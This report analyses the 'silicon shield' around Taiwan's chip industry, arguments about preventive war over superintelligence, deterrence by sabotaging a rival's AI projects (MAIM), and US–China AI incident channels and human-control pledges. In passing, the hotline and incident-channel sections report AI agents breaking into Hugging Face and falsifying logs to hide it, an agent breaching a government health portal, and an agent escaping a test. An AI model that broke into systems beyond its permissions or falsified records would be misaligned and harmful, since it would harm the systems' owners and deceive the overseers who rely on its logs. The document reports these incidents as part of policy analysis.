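The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* that Taiwan's dominance in computer hardware gave the United States and other rich countries a strong reason to prevent an attack on the island. Later writers have also used the phrase "silicon shield" for the claim that China would not attack because it needs the chips too. Both claims hold only if the world depends on Taiwan's fabs, a war would shut them down, and losing them would change a government's decision.

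A war over Taiwan would very likely stop chip production there, even if the factories survived. TSMC relies on ASML's Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and those countries' governments could cut off supplies to a captured factory. ASML and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". The American think tank Defense Priorities calls the captured industry a "hollow prize". Pham and Scholten compare the supply chain to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together, because no country in it can make the chips alone.

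There is much weaker evidence that losing Taiwan's chips would decide what Beijing does. China does have something to lose, since it bought 53.8 percent of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2 percent in 2020, according to the Institute for Security and Development Policy's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*. But Defense Priorities argues that Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought unification was otherwise slipping away. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its trade with Europe. China's Anti-Secession Law sets out political grounds for using force, and economic losses would not remove them.

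Taiwan's chips give the US government a stake in the island without committing it to fight. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) summarises an older claim that compares the chips to Kuwait's oil, which the United States went to war to protect. Defense Priorities replies that a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing its supply of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concludes that American dependence on the chips does not make war between China and Taiwan less likely.

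American officials have mostly described US dependence on Taiwanese chips as a weakness. *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?*, an article in the trade magazine Power Systems Design, interpreted a September 2025 interview with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as a warning that Taiwan could lose American military protection if it kept its near-monopoly on advanced chips. The silicon shield argument assumes that needing Taiwan's chips makes Washington more willing to defend the island, but an administration that resents this dependence may prefer to end it.

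### What happens as production moves abroad

GZERO Media's *Biden, chips, and the silicon shield* describes the usual worry that every chip made in Arizona reduces America's reason to defend Taiwan. Discussing TSMC's plans for Arizona, Japan and Europe, the former Taiwanese legislator Jason Hsu (2022) similarly thought the company could spread out only so far before Taiwan lost its protection. Senior Taiwanese science officials want the most advanced research to stay on the island for the same reason. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) calls the problem a paradox because the more indispensable Taiwan's industry becomes, the harder others work to do without it.

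The Stimson Center argues instead that joint investment ties American interests more closely to Taiwan's. China opposed the January trade agreement, and Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) infers that Beijing cared less about the amount of money involved than about a chip alliance that would limit its leverage. If that inference is right, moving some production abroad may strengthen political ties between the United States and Taiwan even as it reduces American dependence on factories in Taiwan.

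Dependence on Taiwan's chips has barely fallen so far. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the silicon shield to last until the end of the decade and told Taiwan News that an invasion now would be a "depression-level event" for the world economy. On that timeline, a fully duplicated industry would not affect deterrence until the 2030s, after the 2027 and 2028 dates that worry most military planners.

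Some people have proposed making the "silicon shield" explicit by having Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip machinery if China invades. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the idea dates from 2021 and borrows from the "dark forest" deterrence in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that losing the chips would cripple American companies from Apple to General Motors, so Taiwan would be threatening the country whose help it needs. It also considers the threat unnecessary because a conquered TSMC would be of little use to Beijing.

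### Whether export controls weaken the shield

If China cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it loses less when a war destroys the factories. Soon after the first controls, a Hong Kong columnist warned that American chip policy put Taiwan at risk (Dodwell, 2023, in *US-China tech war*). Pham and Scholten explain the risk using the work of the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade prevents war only while leaders expect it to continue. A government that depends on imports and expects to lose them has a motive to fight. In this view, each new restriction gives China a reason to build a substitute for Taiwan's chips, and once it has one, it would lose less in a war.

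Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 100 and thinks an invasion has an even chance of success, so the expected gain is 50.

| Cost of war apart from chips | Cost of losing Taiwan's chips | Expected result of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | −5 |
| 40 | 5 | +5 |
| 80 | 15 | −45 |
| 80 | 5 | −35 |

Controls that cut the value of the chips from 15 to 5 would change Beijing's decision if it expected its other losses from a war to be 40. If it expected those losses to be 80, because it thought it would have to fight the United States or doubted its own army, the controls would make no difference. On this argument, the controls could therefore be decisive only if Beijing were already close to attacking.

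The premise that China has been cut off is also only partly true. It still buys large quantities of less advanced Taiwanese chips for its electronics industry, it can now buy some H200s, and until November it could rent almost any other chip. Pham and Scholten say the controls have not ended China's dependence on foreign machines and software. They recommend narrow controls with clear conditions for removal, but admit that this depends on an assumption about when a war is likely. Someone who thinks a war is most likely in the next few years might sensibly prefer to keep China's armed forces behind now, even if that weakens deterrence in the long term.

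Powers-Riggs and Bresnick go further, arguing that controls could turn the shield into a target, because an attack on Taiwan would now hurt American AI much more than Chinese AI. In the example, this adds a benefit to attacking as well as removing a cost. They also expect the benefit to shrink as production in Arizona grows, so Beijing could see the next few years as a closing window. On this account, moving production abroad raises the danger at first but reduces it in the long run.

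The analysts do not predict such an attack. They describe Taiwan as a fundamentally political issue for Beijing and list reasons for Xi to wait: China's weak economy, doubts about the PLA and a possible belief that AI is overhyped. Their case is an inference from China's incentives, and they cite no Chinese official who has linked the use of force to chips. Beijing's published reasons for keeping force available concern sovereignty.

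### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

Some analysts fear a preventive war over artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task), in which a country attacks to avoid a later decline. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) direct this argument at Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended such a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

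Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a rational rival would do. To have such an advantage, a country would have to be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. China would then see the American programme as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the programme succeeded, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

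Secrecy would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. A race would avoid this danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know how close the United States was, or thought it had a good chance of winning. The first condition would remove the reason to race. The second would be hard to maintain because the project's power use, buildings and staff would probably give it away. The third is inconsistent with the comfortable lead that advocates promise.

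The two also argue that the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with payoffs, here with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper's text describes this game, but it prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did. Let q be Washington's estimate of the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. With these numbers, Washington needs very little trust in China to prefer holding back, because holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

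The conclusion depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If it were 9, Washington would need to be more than 50 percent sure of Chinese restraint before holding back. At 11, it would race even if it were certain that China would not. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think a winner would still face war, loss of control over its own system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. People who believe a winner could avoid those outcomes would assign a higher value and reach the opposite conclusion.

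### How strong the case for preventive war is

The most doubtful premise is the technical one, that advanced AI could give one side a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) notes that such an advantage would require demanding conditions, because even a few surviving Chinese missiles could do unacceptable damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

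American officials have encouraged the fear. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that neither country could risk the other developing a "decisive advantage". It is harder to tell what China's leaders believe. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider it debatable whether Xi thinks human-level AI is close, and note that China has concentrated on applying AI in industry and the armed forces. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

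The case for an attack also depends on how much it would reduce the chance of American dominance. Suppose Beijing puts the loss from American dominance at 100 and the loss from a war over Taiwan at 40. If the war would halve the chance of American dominance, attacking is the smaller expected loss only when Beijing thinks the chance without a war is above 80 percent. If the war would eliminate that chance, the threshold falls to 40 percent. If it would reduce the chance by only a quarter, attacking is always the larger expected loss.

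If China took Taiwan, the United States would probably lose only part of its lead in AI computing power. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, and the first Arizona fab could keep making wafers, though it could not package all of them. The United States would start with roughly five times China's AI computing power, according to Pham and Scholten's figures, and China would lose its own purchases from TSMC. The attack would delay American progress, perhaps by years, but would not put China ahead.

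Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The players had accepted the game's premise that the technology would be decisive, so the result shows what may follow if leaders come to believe this, but it is little evidence of whether they will believe it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the great powers could keep one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any AI project that came too close to giving one of them dominance. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with covert sabotage or a cyberattack on a training run and would bomb a data centre only as a last resort. The paper says it does not advocate attacks and presents MAIM as a situation that may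 soon exist anyway.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would slow both sides down, unlike a race, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that governments would need clear red lines that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat of sabotage. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for a rival state to see in and do damage. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could easily disagree about whether anyone had crossed a line.

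Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if defences improve enough to stop cyberattacks, the threat of attack will rest on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Beijing might then see Taiwan's fabs as the least risky target, because they are much closer to China than any American data centre and are not on American soil. Even a cyberattack during a Taiwan crisis could be misread as the start of a war, since Chinese forces are expected to begin one by attacking American networks.

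Patell and Guest suggest reassurance instead. The United States could make it damaging or difficult for itself to use advanced AI to threaten another country's survival, for example through public commitments, limits written into the systems and rules on who may use them. They acknowledge two serious obstacles. A promise that seems hard to break today may be easy to break for a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful, and a later president may not share the intentions of the one who made it. But reassurance does not have to be complete to work, because in the example above Beijing attacks if it puts the chance of American dominance at 85 percent but waits if it puts the chance at 75 percent.

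## Agreements and emergency channels on military AI

A promise to restrain AI can reassure a rival only if the two governments have a way to discuss that promise. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, let them lapse, and agreed two years later to resume them. Between the first talks and that agreement, their leaders made one written promise about AI and nuclear weapons.

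### The first talks and the nuclear promise

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI at their November 2023 summit near San Francisco, where they also reopened the military channels. Li Yan, writing in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 (2026), traces the present talks to that agreement. Li heads research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank in Beijing.

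American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", Xu and Yang (2024) reported for China Daily in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. In August 2024 Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan agreed to hold another round "at an appropriate time", according to Peng (2024) in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*. That round did not take place before Biden left office.

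At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, which makes it the firmest US–China commitment on military AI so far. It took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It is a political statement with no definitions and no means of checking compliance.

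As of April 2025, the Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. CNAS found in May 2026 that no talks had followed.

### Three summits in 2026

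Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced this on 19 May, four days after Trump left, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Before the next summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead a fuller discussion in mid-September, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

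Each government published its own text after the September summit in Washington. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet at length. The Chinese text makes the same two commitments in almost the same words, but uses "AI" instead of "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions together.

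The American term comes from Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and wants all US documents to use "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. Beijing's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments probably mean the same thing, since American officials apply the term to AI in general. But specialists reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an "SI incident" could in principle mean only a failure of the most advanced systems, which could matter when officials decide what to report.

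Xinhua's Chinese text of the September agreements adds, after eight numbered points, that the two armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), attributed this pledge to China's foreign ministry. The memorandum was Beijing's idea, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a South China Morning Post report.

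In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always under human control", according to the Chinese account cited by The Straits Times. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, carried by The Straits Times. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but did not specify any.

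A day later, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Press reports of the Chinese account mention no such agreement, only Xi's sentence about human control, which is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not refer to armed forces.

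| Date and place | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, near San Francisco | Government talks on AI | Both governments' accounts |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
| May 2026, Beijing | A new government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry announcement |
| September 2026, Washington | Regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' accounts |
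| September 2026, Washington | Memorandum on military crisis communication | Chinese account |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | AI always under human control | Chinese account, as Xi's words |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | One interview with Bessent |

Bessent's Treasury leads the AI dialogue, which covers the "risks and benefits" of the technology in general, while the Pentagon and the PLA discuss collisions and close encounters. The September commitments do not assign military AI to either set of talks, so it is unclear which officials would turn an understanding like the one Bessent described into rules.

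### What a hotline can and cannot do

A hotline lets one government explain an act before the other has reacted to it. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, and US carriers launched aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack, so General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that none was coming.

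Such a call is most useful when the listener can check something the caller says. In the earlier example of a warning system, an alarm during a crisis left a 50 percent chance that an attack was being prepared. Suppose a government that isn't preparing an attack always calls to deny it, and one that is preparing an attack makes the same denial eight times out of ten. The denial lowers the chance only to 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9), still above the one-third threshold at which a government with exposed forces would rather strike first. If the caller instead promises that the aircraft will be back at base within two hours, and only one attacker in ten would keep that promise, the chance falls to 9 percent once they land.

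Chinese officials have often declined to answer American calls. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, on 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. China's defence ministry replied that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, Biden's Asia coordinator, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room on the few occasions when Americans had used it.

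Chinese officials have reasons for refusing to talk in a crisis. A PLA officer who picks up the phone may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position. Beijing also suspects that a reliable hotline would make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which it wants to discourage, so refusing to talk becomes a form of protest. This habit also hurts Beijing, because if its officials stay silent in every crisis, Washington cannot tell whether they are protesting or preparing for war.

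Even a well-staffed hotline is slow compared with the software described in earlier sections. Finding the right official, getting an interpreter and agreeing on a message takes many minutes at best. A hotline can help during a blockade or after a collision, when governments may have days, but it can do little once missiles are in the air.

With AI, the caller may not know what happened, a problem that did not exist in 1967. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. A government relying on such logs could unknowingly give a false assurance.

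### The military channels after September

Military contacts have improved in 2026 but remain modest. In late summer, General Yang Zhibin, who commands the Eastern Theater Command opposite Taiwan, met Admiral Samuel Paparo in Canada for the first commander-level talks in two years. The meeting filled an important gap, because Yang's command had not taken part in the 2024 call. On 2 and 3 November, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington and discussed additional crisis channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides had made little use of the hotline since agreeing to restore it in 2023.

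The promised memorandum was still unsigned when the leaders met in Shenzhen. Taiwan's United Daily News, reporting on the same South China Morning Post story, said the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, while Beijing seemed keen to finish it. An anonymous Chinese analyst quoted in the report thought the working group was too junior. The analyst said the older maritime talks can deal with a near miss between two aircraft, but not with a confrontation over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons. If the memorandum covers only near misses, it will leave out the crises in which a call would matter most.

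### A channel for AI incidents

The AI incident channel is a separate line. Bessent said on 10 November that it would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

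Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed by VOA, thinks a likely trigger for using an emergency channel would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about an incident it does not know about. In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age.

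The two governments would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it through the channel. If the threshold is too low, they will send each other too many reports of minor faults, and if it is too high, they will not use the channel until the damage is obvious. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

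In a Taiwan crisis, the channel's main use would be to tell the other government that an incident was an accident. According to a paper from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS) in Beijing, when governments deeply distrust each other, one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A quick message that a company's AI agent had escaped from a test could prevent that. But the same message would be an obvious excuse for a real attack, so the sender would have to include evidence, such as the agent's identity and a way to stop it.

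### What human control would require

The 2024 promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not restrict AI in the steps leading up to that decision, including detecting an attack, judging how certain the warning is and drafting the options. A leader could give the order personally and still do little more than approve an AI system's output.

Real human control would require at least that the person had evidence from outside the AI system, enough time to weigh it, and the authority to refuse. Time is the scarcest of these. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the warning reaches a Chinese command centre after four, and the crews need ten to launch, officials have 16 minutes to find the leader, describe the warning and receive an answer. China's move towards launch on warning therefore makes human control harder, even if Beijing fully keeps its promise.

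Some experts would limit particular uses of AI instead of banning it. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by CISS, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic because both sides also see benefits in the technology. Sun recommends agreeing on red lines instead. One possible red line would bar software from passing on a launch order without separate human confirmation. CNAS wants working-level experts from both countries to settle such details.

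Bessent's account extends beyond nuclear weapons, but he described the rule's scope in very different ways. In one sentence he said both that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The widest version would rule out an air defence battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The narrowest would permit almost every autonomous weapon now in use, since a person decides to activate the weapon and begin the operation.

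China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks it defined them as weapons that, among other things, humans cannot stop once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The United States has resisted a ban and prefers principles of responsible use, which CNAS says 54 other countries now support. Each government can sincerely promise human control but define it in a way that does not constrain its plans.

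### Whether either side could check

Neither government could verify such a promise with the methods that worked for nuclear arms control. American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, and satellites could photograph silos, but a drone's autonomy is invisible from outside. If inspectors could examine 20 randomly chosen drones from a large fleet in which 5 percent carried forbidden software, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of those drones. But the owner could load the software onto the whole fleet after they left. Neither armed force is likely to let the other read its code anyway, because the code would reveal how to defeat the weapon.

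The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is easier to trust, even without inspection, because neither leader has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war and both have an interest in keeping that power for themselves. With conventional drones, militaries have an incentive to allow autonomy, because jamming can cut drones off from their operators. CNAS concedes that Beijing has a poor record on earlier bilateral commitments, such as the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. A promise that puts a military at a disadvantage and is impossible to check would probably not survive the first weeks of a war.

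### Proposals that either side could check

Other proposals concern behaviour that the rival can see for itself. They would do less to limit AI, but a violation would be visible.

Washington and Beijing signed an understanding in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities. They could extend it to large drone exercises and to tests of autonomous ships near the Strait. Each side could check the other's notices with satellites and radar, and each accurate notice would make the next one more believable. But notice helps only those who want to avoid surprise. Beijing did not announce its large deployment of November 2026, and some analysts think this was deliberate.

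In 2014 the two countries also agreed on rules of behaviour for when their ships and aircraft meet. The rules assume that someone on board can answer a radio. CNAS asks what should happen when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's, and recommends working out new rules in advance. These could require every uncrewed vessel to identify itself as uncrewed, give a contact who can answer for it, and keep a minimum distance from crewed ships. China and the United States might also agree to return captured drones within a fixed time. China returned one in 2016 after seizing it. Crews on both sides would see at once whether the other side was complying with these rules.

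Airlines have become safer partly because pilots can report mistakes without punishment. Two governments could similarly exchange facts about a malfunction without either admitting fault, which would avoid the kind of quarrel over an apology that prolonged the Hainan crisis. Li Yan proposes a mechanism for risk warnings and incident notification, together with red lines for especially dangerous conduct. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes similar ideas in its survey of Chinese expert opinion. The main obstacle is that a frank report reveals a weakness that the rival could exploit. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

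Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends building up to such arrangements through regular meetings where technical experts share information without bargaining, and leaving export controls to other negotiators. This approach would make sense because an engineer's warning about a dangerous fault is useful even if the two countries agree on nothing else.

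### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

Trump and Xi have adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but their governments use it differently. In American writing, strategic stability usually means that rivals have little reason to strike first or to race for weapons. A hotline contributes to it, as does a defence of Taiwan strong enough to persuade Beijing not to attack. Beijing uses the phrase to describe the whole political relationship, including how Washington treats Taiwan.

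After the September summit, Wang Yi explained what China means by "respect", "fairness" and "reciprocity" in a briefing that Xinhua published on 26 September. He said respect means respecting each other's sovereignty, territorial integrity and core interests. Fairness means not seeking a one-sided absolute advantage, and reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other. On these definitions, selling arms to Taiwan violates the principle of respect, and trying to keep China permanently behind in AI violates the principle of fairness.

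*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Zongyuan Zoe Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington publicized purchases and trade boards and left Taiwan out of its fact sheet, while Beijing made Taiwan central to its account. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wants the framework to extend the trade truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and encourage Washington to restrain Taiwan.

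The American wording has since moved closer to the Chinese. In May the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September the White House wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the formula that Wang then explained. The White House may have regarded "respect" as a courtesy, and Bessent left it out of the November speech, using "balance and reciprocity". But Beijing can now cite an American document when it objects that Washington is ignoring China's core interests. Wu Xinbo, the Fudan University scholar, came close to doing so in November when he told Global Times that the Taiwan question "bears directly on strategic stability".

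In the American sense of strategic stability, a dispute over Taiwan is the best reason to keep talking about dangerous weapons, while in the Chinese sense it damages the relationship that makes the talks possible. The planned action plan for strategic stability could settle which meaning applies to the AI channel, but the governments could also leave the question open, since the ambiguity allowed them to agree.

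### Whether a Taiwan dispute would stop the AI talks

Shattuck warned that a new quarrel over Taiwan could cut off the AI talks, as Pelosi's visit cut off the military ones. Beijing also broke off talks on nuclear risks in July 2024 over arms sales, and it suspended climate talks in 2022, so talks on civilian subjects are not safe either. The obvious trigger would be Trump's approval of the $14 billion arms package. Beijing would want to respond, and suspending a new dialogue would do China less harm than a trade war or a military clash.

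Beijing closed the earlier channels in 2022 partly because Washington valued them more. This time, however, Beijing has been more eager than Washington for the military memorandum, and Xi has personally endorsed the AI dialogue. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that campaigns against the risks of superintelligence, gathers statements by Xi and other leaders that suggest real concern about AI's risks. Talking with Washington as an equal about such an important technology also gives Beijing the status it seeks. Breaking off the talks would hurt both countries, so it would be a less effective way to punish Washington.

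The talks have also continued through one serious dispute. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead and Xi repeated the call for cooperation on AI. The $11.1 billion arms package of December 2025 and the drills that followed did not prevent the Beijing summit five months later, and Beijing left the military talks in place that time.

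This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Washington has approved no large sale since the AI talks resumed, and the calm of 2026 may depend partly on that delay. It also depends on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while both of them were in power, The Straits Times reported, but Trump has two years left in office. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, when a new Congress will also be pressing for tighter chip controls. Another CISS paper describes a cycle in which Washington restricts Chinese robots and power equipment, a Chinese agency reports a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba bans Claude internally. The paper warns that more of this could undermine the dialogue even without a dispute over Taiwan.

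Beijing would probably postpone the formal dialogue for at least some months after a visit or arms sale comparable to those it has protested before. The incident channel has a better chance of staying open if technical staff run it and neither leader treats it as a concession. Triolo thinks it could remain useful during periods of tension. The two governments could improve its chances by agreeing in the memorandum not to close an emergency line in protest. That would be a much smaller request than keeping disputes over Taiwan from affecting the rest of the relationship, and Beijing would lose little leverage because China would need the warnings too.

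The talks could also fail without any announcement. The 2024 Geneva dialogue ended without a quarrel over Taiwan when the promised next round never took place. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. If officials hold that conversation but never name the people who will answer an alert, the channel will exist only in the two September texts, even if neither government suspends it.
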